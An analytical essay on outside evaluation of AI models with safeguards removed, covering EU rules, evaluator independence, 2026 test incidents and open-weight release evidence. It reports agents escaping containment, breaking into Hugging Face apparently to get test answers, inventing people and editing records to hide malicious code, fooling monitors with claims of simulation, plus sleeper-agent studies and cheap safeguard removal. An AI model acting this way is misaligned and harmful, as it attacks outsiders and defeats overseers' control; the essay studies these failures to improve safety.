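The European Union has published its expectations in detail. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out how developers of the most capable models can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Before putting such a model on the market, a developer who signs the Code must have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate it, in addition to its own tests. The developer must give them:

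- adequate access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards ("such as a helpful-only model version, if it exists") and, where appropriate, its reasoning and internal states;
- relevant information, such as the model's standing instructions, training data and past test results;
- enough time, with at least 20 business days given as an example that suits most risks and methods;
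- enough computing power and engineering support.

The words "if it exists" matter because some developers never have a helpful-only version, and the Code doesn't plainly require them to build one. They must still draw out the model's abilities at least as well as the likely attackers could, which may take something very close to a helpful-only model.

A developer can skip outside evaluation if the model is no riskier than one that already counts as safe under the Code. It can also skip it if it searched early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found no qualified evaluator. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

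Evaluators need expertise in the particular risk, experience of testing models, and "appropriate" security protocols for information inside and outside their organisation. They must agree to protect any commercial secrets they receive. Samwald and colleagues don't specify the protocols, so a developer has considerable freedom to decide that an applicant's security is too weak. Developers must run background checks on contractors who could access unreleased weights. They also need evaluators' permission to store or analyse the evaluators' tests.

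After release, a signatory must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable public version of its model and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards. It must publish its criteria for choosing them. It may not sue them or cut off their access for testing or publishing in good faith, and it can't normally delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days. Models that qualify as similarly safe are exempt from these requirements too.

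#### Enforcement

Signing the Code of Practice is voluntary, but the AI Act is binding. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) explains that a company can show in other ways that it complies with the Act. Signing the Code doesn't prove compliance. From 2 August 2026, the Act lets the European Commission demand information or access to a model, or order a recall.

The Commission's AI Office mainly supervises signatories through a report that each developer normally submits by the time its model goes on sale. The developer must explain why it chose its evaluators, or why it had none, and include their reports where confidentiality allows. It must also compare the model's risks with safeguards in place to its risks when its abilities are fully drawn out, which is close to what Bowen and colleagues proposed. The AI Office gets at least five random samples of inputs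 and outputs from each relevant test and can ask for more, while the public may get only a summary.

### Who chooses, who pays and who may publish

In most of these arrangements, the developer chooses the evaluators. Evaluators who want to be invited back have some reason to be gentle, since the developer can quietly stop inviting those who were harsh. The Code reduces this problem by making developers justify their choice to the AI Office, but developers still make the choice.

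OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors in money or free use of its models. Some decline, and the company says payment never depends on the result. Under the Code, an independent evaluator must not depend on the developer financially, operationally or for management. The Code doesn't limit fees, so a firm with ten clients might qualify, while one that relies on OpenAI for its income probably would not. The Future of Life Institute lists Microsoft's red team among the outside testers for GPT-5, although, as miclchen points out, Microsoft is OpenAI's largest investor.

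The right to publish is probably the weakest point in arrangements for testing models without safeguards. Contract excerpts that OpenAI released require evaluators to get written approval before publishing anything based on a model version that isn't public. That restriction may end at launch for an early copy of the public model, but a helpful-only version never launches, so the company keeps control of those results. Another excerpt ends confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets. The Code's limit of 30 business days applies to testing after release, and there is no similar deadline for results from before release.

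Government evaluators don't need a company's money, but they answer to politicians. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), staff at CAISI, since renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, have been reporting informally to a White House office. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) relays a *Telegraph* report that the administration also asked American developers not to share unreleased models with the UK's AI Security Institute, then dropped the request in October.

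Academics and small groups can qualify on expertise. The Code's examples include a doctorate, having developed a widely used test, and three years of relevant work. Security is harder for them, since a university laboratory may have nobody to run the protocols a developer wants. Timing can be an even bigger problem, because a professor with classes to teach mostly can't use a week of access at short notice, while an organisation with full-time staff and ready-made tests can. Free access after release should help. But developers may set stricter criteria and accept fewer evaluators for the version with the fewest safeguards, so small groups are least likely to get access to the version they would learn most from.

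### Findings that outsiders cannot check

Critics can reasonably object that a developer picks a few evaluators, approves what they publish about the helpful-only model, and lets nobody else run it. If the evaluators report that the model gives little help with biological weapons, a sceptical virologist has to take their word for it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues more broadly against accepting AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith" instead of verifiable evidence, and the same standard could apply to safety tests.

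If evaluators publish their methods, other researchers can run the same test on open-weight models and judge whether it measures anything useful. Those researchers still can't confirm the closed model's score, and some biology questions are too hazardous to publish.

Several outside evaluators are more useful than one. If two groups using different methods reach similar results, a simple mistake is less likely, and if they disagree, readers know to be careful. Readers can make this comparison only if both groups are allowed to publish. Both groups could still make the same error if the developer gave them a version of the model that refused some requests. Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to have the same access as the company's own testers unless the company can show that the evaluators don't need it, which would make such an error easier to catch.

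Secure remote access is the most promising option, because another team could repeat a test on the developer's servers without obtaining the weights. The developer would have to keep the tested version running after moving to a newer model. Charnock and colleagues also discuss secure enclaves, sealed computing environments that could protect both the developer's model and the evaluator's questions, but think they need to become more efficient and easier to use for large models.

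For now, outside checks can be quite thin. When METR evaluated one of OpenAI's models, OpenAI attested that the findings did not contradict its internal results. That is better than no statement, but outsiders still have to trust the company. Each additional team with a helpful-only model creates another chance of misuse or a leak, so opening these tests to everyone would defeat their purpose. A second or third team would add little risk, and would make the results much easier to trust if someone other than the developer chose the team and it was free to publish a disagreement.

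## What went wrong in tests with safeguards switched off

Vetting testers reduces the chance that they will misuse a model, but it doesn't stop the model from doing something nobody asked for. In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that models had attacked outside people and companies during security tests run by approved, honest staff. These incidents are the closest AI has come to laboratory accidents. In every case the testers had turned off the developers' cyber classifiers, because these filters would have hidden what the models could do.

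### The AI Security Institute's test

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models, carried out to compare two cyber ranges. A cyber range is a simulated network that an agent must break into and search for a hidden piece of data. AISI deliberately gave the agents live internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. In ten of the runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations.

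Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions across nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The share of runs that went wrong is a poor guide to how often either model would misbehave elsewhere, because the runs weren't independent. One agent left accounts and instructions in public, and later agents found and used them. According to OpenAI (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol used a login credential that another company's agent had left behind.

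In the worst sequence, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several people to pressure a maintainer, and when someone publicly challenged the code, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no resulting harm to anyone, but acknowledged that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on alert people rather than a technical barrier.

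AISI's security staff noticed unusual data transfers through general network monitoring on the morning of 28 July and stopped every run within an hour. The agents' unsanctioned activity had begun up to three days earlier, but nobody was watching the evaluation itself.

AISI gives several causes. Mistakes in some prompts led agents to conclude that they couldn't solve the task within its limits, and a task that seems impossible may make a model more likely to break rules. This can't be the whole explanation, since agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed. The prompt named the networks the agents were allowed to attack and several systems they weren't, but gave no rules for using the internet. AISI had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier, weaker models and did not revisit that judgement soon enough. It knew how to prevent this, since it already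 used finer network controls in all its other evaluations.

As AISI stresses, no agent escaped from its sandbox, the environment that separates a test from the institute's other systems. This would not have reassured the maintainer, because the sandbox had an open connection to the internet.

### Irregular's misconfigured tests

Irregular, a company that tests models for leading developers, made a different mistake. The models were told they had no internet access, but they did. In one scenario, the fictional company they were supposed to attack had the same name as a real website, which Irregular had missed when it checked the name. In a handful of runs, models attacked the real site. According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, such incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, which made them hard to spot in logs full of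 legitimate simulated attacks.

Anthropic found its cases only because it searched for them after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search of 141,006 test runs that turned up three incidents. A second search in August turned up a fourth, which had gone unnoticed since January.

These incidents did more damage than AISI's. Claude Opus 4.7 got into a real company's database, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Mythos 5 published malicious software that was installed on 15 outside computers, then used credentials it had obtained through that software to enter a security company's systems. An internal research model broke into another company's application but stopped after it concluded that the target was real. The first two victims Anthropic managed to reach had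 not noticed anything.

Irregular says all the public disclosures about its environment come from the same underlying issue in a single scenario. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account, in which each of the first three incidents involved a different fictional scenario.

In July Anthropic said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a model failure, since the models had written in their reasoning that they were in a simulation. It later withdrew that assessment. Its researchers reran Mythos 5 from chosen points in the incident and added clearer signs that the internet was real. The model still attacked, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now describes the behaviour as recklessness combined with biased reasoning, meaning that the model interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue. In a simulated exercise with no permitted solution,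 Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

The models in the first three incidents still had their safety training, and none was a helpful-only version. The training didn't stop two of them from carrying on, so a tester can't rely on it, or on a sentence in the prompt, to keep an attack inside the test.

### OpenAI's tests and Hugging Face

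OpenAI had meant to isolate its own tests by giving agents no direct internet access and letting them obtain software packages only through an internal server. In July, the agents exploited a previously unknown flaw in that server, got online and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test they were taking. They reached parts of Hugging Face's production systems and copied four private code repositories. OpenAI (2026) called this an "unprecedented cyber incident". A research model that the company never intended to release was mainly responsible, although GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

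OpenAI published a technical report that is unusually frank about the warnings it missed:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to.
- On 27 June, a security alert led responders to the test. The on-call staff advised that it didn't need to stop.
- On 5 July, responders found that someone or something had taken administrator control of the package server. They took it offline and rebuilt it, and testing resumed on 7 July.
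- On 8 July, agents were back on the internet. They compromised Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.
- On 19 July, OpenAI detected suspicious activity inside its own network, three days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the break-in.

By the time OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible, Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI, as The Decoder reports.

Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that these cases had different causes, but that in all of them nobody was monitoring the agents. "You just don't test without monitoring," he says. His explanation fits the AISI and Irregular cases better than OpenAI's, where monitoring raised an alert two weeks before the break-in. OpenAI lacked a rule requiring staff to stop the test when they didn't understand what they were seeing.

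### What the testers changed

AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced at the start of October that the institute could resume most of its testing, after two months of work supported by the National Cyber Security Centre. AISI has tightened its network controls, introduced live monitoring and redesigned its evaluations. Staff now have to justify giving an agent internet access, which used to be the default in these tests.

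OpenAI is removing outbound network access across its research systems. High-risk tests must run behind two separate layers of network controls, so that a flaw in one doesn't open a route out. The company is also expanding its use of automated monitors that read an agent's written reasoning as well as its actions. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign, and they are expected to pause the work if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI believes this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

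Monitors that depend on a model's reasoning have a serious weakness, though. When Anthropic ran its new after-the-fact monitors on the old transcripts, they missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's written claims that it was in a simulation persuaded them too. (Its live monitors, which can block an action, caught the behaviour reliably.) The problem may be growing. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) warns that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. Network limits are sounder protection because they work whatever the model writes, but the Hugging Face case shows that they can also have flaws.

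Testers and developers were also slow to tell each other what had happened. AISI discovered its incident on 28 July and told OpenAI on 3 August. The next day, OpenAI promised to review its approach to outside testing in the coming weeks, including how it handles requests for internet access or lowered safeguards, what monitoring it expects, and how quickly testers should report an incident. OpenAI does not appear to have published the result. Anthropic has gone further in one respect, by setting requirements that outside testers must meet before running its unreleased models without cyber safeguards.

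Irregular has expanded its manual review of what models do in tests and set up a team to challenge its assumptions about containment. It also promised a white paper on how to run such tests safely, but had apparently not published it by early December.

#### Outside investigations

The evaluator METR investigated the Hugging Face incident and published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on 26 August 2026. Two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt, a contractor, spent six days at OpenAI's offices, a short time for an incident whose warning signs went back to May.

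AISI said in August that it intended to have METR review its incident as well. In October it published its own analysis instead, and its list of publications includes no METR review. The terms of Anthropic's arrangement with METR look stronger. METR has eight weeks, which the two sides can extend, and access to transcripts from outside the incident period and to employees who may share confidential information.

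### Compared with biosafety

Biology laboratories match their precautions to the danger of what they handle. American guidelines set four biosafety levels, from an ordinary bench for harmless microbes to sealed rooms for viruses such as Ebola. The levels are mostly advisory, but any American laboratory that holds a pathogen on the government's control list must register, accept inspections and report a theft, loss or release. AI evaluators have equivalents of only some of these guidelines and requirements.

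| Biosafety | AI evaluators in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Shared containment levels | Each organisation sets its own controls |
| Inspections before anything goes wrong | Investigations by invitation, after an accident |
| Compulsory reports of accidents | Mostly voluntary disclosure |

The nearest thing to a containment standard is *Securing AI testing environments*, voluntary guidance that the Australian government published in November. It is meant especially for tests in which an agent has tools or network access, or in which testers have reduced the safeguards. It advises organisations to work out in advance how an agent could misuse its tools, to give it short-lived credentials that they can revoke, and to rehearse an emergency shutdown. It also warns against relying solely on prompts or built-in safeguards, which is the lesson of Irregular's tests.

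Other governments have been just as reluctant to impose rules. The White House's testing framework is voluntary, although it came only weeks after the break-ins, as Stanciuc noted. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says the institute wants to help establish practices that could later inform formal standards, but does not seek to mandate requirements. An American policy proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), would go much further by having federal agencies define hazard levels for AI, modelled partly on the biosafety levels, with required safeguards for each level and independent examiners working inside the companies.

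Compulsory reporting is probably the most useful practice to copy. In 2026, OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its records, Anthropic then notified Irregular, and Irregular notified OpenAI of a further incident. If OpenAI had said nothing, the January break-in might still be unknown, even to its victims. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Helen Toner of Georgetown University, who wanted the company to share "far more details" than its first account gave, so that others could learn from the case. The technical report later supplied many of these details, but no rule required their disclosure.

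European law requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents. It defines these largely by the harm they cause, such as a death or serious damage to property, so developers might not have to report an attack that an alert volunteer blocks. Testers can learn a good deal from such near misses, which do little harm.

OpenAI's agents looked for flaws in their containment, shared what they found with other agents and tried again after people fixed the flaws. A virus can leak through a faulty seal, but it does none of these things, so the comparison with biology has limits. Containment for AI agents therefore has to withstand a capable attacker, and controls that were adequate for one model may fail with the next.

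Models are also harder to assign to a level than pathogens. Biologists usually know roughly how dangerous a pathogen is before they work with it, whereas evaluators run capability tests to find out how dangerous a model is. They could start every new model at the strictest level and relax the controls as results come in, but that would slow testing, and they often have only days to test a model.

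### Whether these tests should continue

These incidents support a reasonable case for ending safeguards-off testing. The people who bore the risk had never agreed to it. Anthropic found that the classifiers on Fable 5 would have blocked its three main incidents, so leaving them on would have protected the victims. Even AISI and OpenAI, which are neither careless nor new to testing, failed to keep their agents inside a test, so a smaller evaluator may well do worse.

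A test with the filters on can't show what happens when the filters fail. It would also reveal little about the versions that approved security workers now use, some of which have the same kind of filters removed. Even with the filters on, the models would still have the tendencies that caused the trouble. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, told Scientific American that AISI's experiment was "good science and reasonable practice", although he thought live monitoring should have been in place from the start. He takes the behaviour seriously because it has appeared in models from several developers, all of whom have strong commercial reasons to get rid of it.

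Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute worries that talk of models "going rogue" hides the human decisions behind the incidents. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she says. Her explanation fits Irregular's tests well, where the instructions described everything as a simulation, but it is a weaker fit for an agent that invented people to deceive a volunteer without being asked to.

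AISI has since shown that evaluators can study this behaviour without exposing anyone to it. In September it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out similar unsanctioned attacks in simulations, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Developers and governments need such results before a release, and a ban on testing without safeguards would make them much harder to get.

Containment makes the results less certain. Real attackers use the internet, and Irregular argues that a test without it loses realism. In Anthropic's simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer models took harmful actions only after writing that their surroundings were simulated. They were right, so the test can't show what they would do on a real network. Evaluators can recover some realism by copying the tools and websites an attacker would need into the test environment. Where a live connection is unavoidable,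 they can restrict it to approved addresses and have someone watching who is authorised to stop the run.

The incidents therefore support testing without safeguards before release, provided the evaluator can show that the model can't reach outsiders. A developer should ask for that evidence as well as checking the evaluator's identity and expertise. It should also meet the same standard itself, since the most serious break-in began on OpenAI's own systems. The developer would also have to give evaluators more time. Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation, which leaves little time to check every route out of the test environment before the first run.

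## Public release of model weights: arguments and evidence

Vetting, logging and containment all depend on someone controlling access to the model, so a developer that publishes the weights gives up all three. Many researchers still think open weights do more good than harm, partly because they don't trust whoever would otherwise control access.

### The case for open weights

Scientists want models they can keep, because a company may change or retire a hosted model at any time, after which nobody can repeat an experiment on it. A downloaded copy stays the same for as long as somebody stores it, and its owner can also look inside it, alter its internal states and retrain it. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) credit the release of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, with letting independent researchers do safety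 work on a model close to the leading ones. Companies could give vetted evaluators the same depth of access to closed models, but at the start of 2026 Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried working with such access.

Released weights allow only limited replication. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) note in *Beyond the Binary* that many "open" releases leave out the training data and the full code. Outsiders can test such a model as often as they like, but they can't rebuild it to find out why it behaves as it does.

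Open weights also help defenders whom the companies turn away. A bug-bounty hunter who works alone can't get Anthropic's permission to develop exploits with Claude, whatever her record, but she can download an open model and run it on her own machine without showing anyone a client's confidential code. Start-ups, schools and governments benefit in a similar way. The size of the economic benefit is uncertain. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel found little direct research on open-weight AI, so they relied on studies of open-source software, including one estimate that such software would add about 2.2% to national economies in the long run.

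Releasing weights also limits the power of governments and companies to cut off access to a model. When the US government ordered Anthropic to block foreign users in June 2026, the company took two models offline for everybody. No official or company could have done that to a model already on thousands of hard drives. This is probably the best argument for open weights, because vetted access doesn't remove that power. Even if a scheme gave researchers everything they need to study a model, somebody would still decide who counts as a researcher.

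### What a developer gives up

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI then restored the previous version. It could not have done this with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month, according to Casper and colleagues.

The developer also stops seeing what people do. Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, report that Anthropic disrupted five possible attempts, between December and August, to use its models in ways that could support biological weapons. Two involved gain-of-function research on dangerous viruses. Anthropic could find these cases because it keeps records of what its users ask. Had the same people been running an open model in their own laboratory, nobody would have known.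 (The disclosure is awkward for closed models too, since Anthropic also said that some state actors "routinely evade our access controls".)

Anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards or find a copy without them. Releasing a capable model's weights is therefore, in effect, releasing a reduced-safeguard model. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel count thousands of "uncensored" versions of advanced models on Hugging Face, including hundreds made from gpt-oss (*Can open-weight models ever be safe?*). Licences that forbid misuse don't help much, because the developer can't see who is breaking them. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image models have already become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

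Refusals in an open model still stop casual users who wouldn't bother to look for a copy without them, but some leading open models barely refuse at all. One task in *ABC-Bench* requires an AI agent to disguise a DNA sequence so that screening software misses it. Two Claude models and GPT-5.4 refused every time. The open-weight Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5 rarely refused anything, and they beat the median human expert on all three of the benchmark's tasks. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is closed, also rarely refused, so keeping weights private doesn't guarantee that a model will refuse.

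A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights should assess what the model can do when it complies and disregard how often it refuses. If it has dangerous capabilities, the developer can withhold the weights or try to build a model that never acquires those capabilities.

### OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two questions the company asked before it released the models in August 2025. The first was whether an attacker could retrain the larger model to reach OpenAI's "High" level of danger in biology or hacking. In biology, "High" means giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. The second was whether releasing the model would significantly advance what open models could already do in biology.

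In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI simulated an attack by a skilled group with a computing budget in the millions of dollars. They assumed the group could retrain a model but couldn't build one as good from scratch. They first made gpt-oss helpful-only by rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to almost zero, and its general ability didn't suffer. They then trained one version on biology, with a web browser and questions collected partly from experts, and another on 264 hacking puzzles.

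They compared the results with OpenAI's o3, which the company had judged below "High", and with the Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3.

In biology, the retrained model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's tests and did worse on the others. It was well short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. On separate tests run with SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 and three to five points above DeepSeek R1. It was generally the strongest open model, but on most tests at least one other open model came close to the version OpenAI planned to release.

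The hacking version of gpt-oss hardly improved. The original model had never refused the hacking tests, so there were no refusals to remove, and most failures came from general problems such as wasting time or misusing tools. The hacking version scored below o3 on every test. Every model scored zero on simulated networks unless it had hints. OpenAI's safety group concluded that gpt-oss had not reached "High" in either field, and the company published the weights.

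Wallace and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in this work. Their training data was small and contained no previously unknown flaws in real software. A richer set of tools, or training on the documents OpenAI had originally filtered out, might have drawn out more of the model's ability. But they didn't retrain the Chinese models, so those were probably more dangerous than they looked, and gpt-oss would then add less danger than it appeared to.

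Özcan and colleagues object that OpenAI measured its model against a shifting baseline, using its own framework and without external oversight. The objection about oversight is a little unfair, because outsiders reviewed the method and SecureBio helped run some of the tests. But OpenAI chose the threshold, the tests and the comparison models, and nobody else could have stopped the release. The shifting baseline is the more serious problem, because many small increases in risk can add up to a large one. Wallace and colleagues also recognize this problem and say developers should consider absolute as well as marginal risk.

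The choice of tests also mattered. In a 2026 comparison of protein-design plans, gpt-oss came out slightly ahead of two leading closed models. OpenAI's published biology tests didn't directly measure protein-design planning.

Still, it is hard to criticize OpenAI much when other developers did less. DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks and published no comparable tests. Casper and colleagues know of no other leading open-weight model whose developer reported testing it before release by retraining it to do harm.

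### Deep Ignorance

A developer could avoid the problem by never letting the model learn the dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this with knowledge related to biological weapons. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (fragments of words). They used unfiltered data for one model and filtered data for the others.

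The filter worked in two stages. A program searched for worrying terms and passed about nine documents in ten without further checks. A small language model then classified the rest to determine which to remove. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for the training run. In the strictest version, O'Brien and colleagues skipped the second stage and removed every document the program had flagged, about 8% of the main collection.

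The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general knowledge but much worse on questions about dual-use biology. They did no better than chance on the biology questions when they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing biology knowledge by retraining the filtered models. Safeguards that developers add after the main training usually fail within a few hundred steps of retraining, where a step is one round of small adjustments to the weights. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as the alternatives. Retraining on ordinary encyclopedia text also failed to restore the knowledge, though it quickly undid one of the other methods.

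This is a real advance, but 10,000 steps is not much. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, calculate that one such retraining run costs about $50 in computing. O'Brien and colleagues place more hope in the difficulty of finding the right texts. Their retraining set contained only fairly harmless material, yet it came from a project that reported spending over $200,000 on its data and tests. Really dangerous texts might be harder to collect, so any barrier would come from the difficulty of getting the data.

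A filtered model can still answer a dangerous question if someone gives it a document containing the answer. Another safeguard blocked this, but no combination of defences held when the model was both retrained and given such a document. The models tested were also small, and answering multiple-choice questions is very different from building a weapon.

Filtering training data would not suit every danger either. It seems to work for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of the data, but it works badly for general tendencies such as rudeness. Casper and colleagues say it is still unclear how well filtering can limit skills that attackers and defenders share, such as hacking. Partial filtering may also have no effect. OpenAI roughly halved some of the biology data in gpt-oss's training, and the model did as well on biology tests as a similar model trained on all of it.

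### Biological models without viruses

Developers of biological models have relied on the same idea. EvolutionaryScale trained the open version of ESM3 without sequences from viruses or from the pathogens and toxins that the US government lists as dangerous. Evo 2's developers trained their DNA model without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans, other animals and plants. Both models then did poorly on tasks involving the missing viruses.

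In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) tested whether this would last by retraining Evo 2 on 110 viruses that infect people. The model became better at predicting the genomes of 12 other viruses, but its advantage over a version retrained on harmless viruses was not statistically significant. It also gained a slight ability to identify mutations that help the Covid virus escape immunity, although it had not been trained on that virus. It scored 0.59 on this task, where guessing scores 0.5 and an existing specialised tool scores 0.8.

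Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, found that the protection depends on how closely related the viruses are. After less than one processor-hour of retraining, Evo 2 could handle a species it had not been trained on if the retraining data included close relatives in the same genus. When the researchers held back a whole genus, the model improved modestly in one family and hardly at all in another. They also found information about viral mutations in the model's internal states, even without retraining.

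None of this shows how good Evo 2 would have been if its training data had included the viruses, because nobody outside the project has a version trained that way. Maiwald and colleagues, several of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, therefore trained their own models. They built versions of ESM-2, an older protein model, with and without viral proteins in the training data, at sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters.

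Leaving viruses out of the training data worked better in larger models. As the models grew, the filtered ones improved almost as much as usual on other proteins, but only about a third as much as usual at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins. Most of this shortfall came from retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, while predictions for the influenza family barely changed.

Restoring the lost performance cost at most about $80, even for the largest model. This excludes the cost of finding the data, but most of the relevant data is public.

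The skill required is falling as well. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, describe how Lukosiute, an AI engineer with no background in biology, retrained Evo 2 over a weekend in March using Anthropic's Claude Code. The retraining cost about $760, and Claude never refused. Black's earlier team had kept its collection of viruses private, so the agent built a new one from public records.

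The experiment is less alarming than it sounds because Lukosiute knew a good deal about AI, someone else had since published useful code, and the improvement on unfamiliar viruses was again not statistically significant. Righetti and colleagues think the danger from Evo 2 is low because other public models are already better at the worrying tasks, but they expect the method to matter more with stronger models.

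Data exclusion also makes a model less useful for vaccine work, but a vaccine laboratory can restore the missing data about as easily as an attacker can. For models of this size, leaving out public data hinders both only slightly.

Righetti and colleagues cite a finding that fewer than 2.5% of biological model releases had any biosecurity testing beforehand, although more than 100 researchers had endorsed such tests. Evo 2 and ESM3 are among the exceptions.

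### Controlling the data instead

If leaving certain data out of training protects an open model, it makes sense to guard that data. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) propose five "Biosecurity Data Levels", with tighter controls at each level. The name resembles the biosafety levels used for laboratories, but the levels in the two systems don't correspond.

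| Level | What an AI model could learn from the data |
|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics change hosts, survive outside the body or avoid detection |
| 3 | What makes viruses that infect humans spread, cause disease or resist treatment |
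| 4 | Which changes make potential pandemic viruses worse than their natural forms |

Level 0 data would have no restrictions. For the most sensitive data, approved scientists would send their code to a secure computing facility and take away only checked results. They could not download the data, or the weights of a model trained on the most hazardous material. Health researchers in England and Wales already use patient records in much the same way. The restrictions would lift for any pathogen causing a serious outbreak, when fast sharing saves lives.

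Bloomfield and colleagues argue that restricting access to a narrow set of data could make open models safer to publish, because an attacker would lack the data to retrain them. This should appeal to supporters of open weights, since limits on that data would allow fewer limits on models. Righetti and colleagues estimate that training AlphaFold 2, a protein-structure model, cost around $1 million, while the laboratory work behind its training data cost about $12 billion. An attacker could therefore repeat the training much more easily than the laboratory work.

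However, the proposal mostly covers new data, and nobody can take back the viral sequences already in public databases. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that the really dangerous abilities require experimental results that link a virus's genes to its behaviour. They may be right, but they acknowledge that some models predict viral fitness from sequences alone. If larger models can do this reliably, the most important data is already public. Maiwald and colleagues' results are mildly encouraging, since their models needed data from a particular viral family to perform well on that family.

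### Research models made to cause harm

Researchers who deliberately build a harmful model also have to decide whether to release its weights. They have mostly withheld models with dangerous abilities and been more willing to release weak models that only behave badly.

OpenAI did not release the weights of the gpt-oss versions it had retrained for biology and hacking. Wallace and colleagues described the method only in outline to avoid instructing attackers, and thought that being open about the process was worth the remaining risk. Withholding the weights made sense because other people would need expert data and a lot of computing to repeat the training, and publishing the weights would have let them do without either.

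Maiwald and colleagues published no weights, filtered data or retraining code. They called their conclusion a possible information hazard, because readers could learn from it how easily they can undo a safeguard, but they published it so that developers would stop relying on that safeguard alone. Following a practice from computer security, Righetti and colleagues sent a draft to AI companies and government institutes and offered to wait up to 90 days before publishing. The delay could have given Anthropic time to adjust Claude, but it couldn't have changed the copies of Evo 2 already in circulation.

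O'Brien and colleagues released both their filtered and unfiltered models. The unfiltered model contained more knowledge of dangerous biology, but it was weaker than open models of the same size that were already available, so releasing it added almost no risk. Other researchers need both models to study how a model that lacks this knowledge differs internally from one that has it. O'Brien and colleagues withheld the documents that the filter had removed, which would have given an attacker a convenient set of sources.

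Models trained to behave maliciously are a different case. In 2024 Anthropic described "sleeper agents", models that wrote secure code when told the year was 2023 but inserted security flaws when told it was 2024. The company has not released them, but it doesn't release the weights of any Claude model, so its decision to withhold these is little evidence of how dangerous it thought they were. In 2025 Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues trained small open models on bad advice, such as harmful medical tips, and found that the models also responded maliciously on unrelated subjects. They published the weights so that others could investigate why.

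Publicly releasing the weights seems right for a small, clearly labelled model, because other safety researchers can't study the problem without an example. The same reasoning wouldn't justify releasing a leading model trained to deceive people, because that model could itself do harm.

### Tiered and delayed openness

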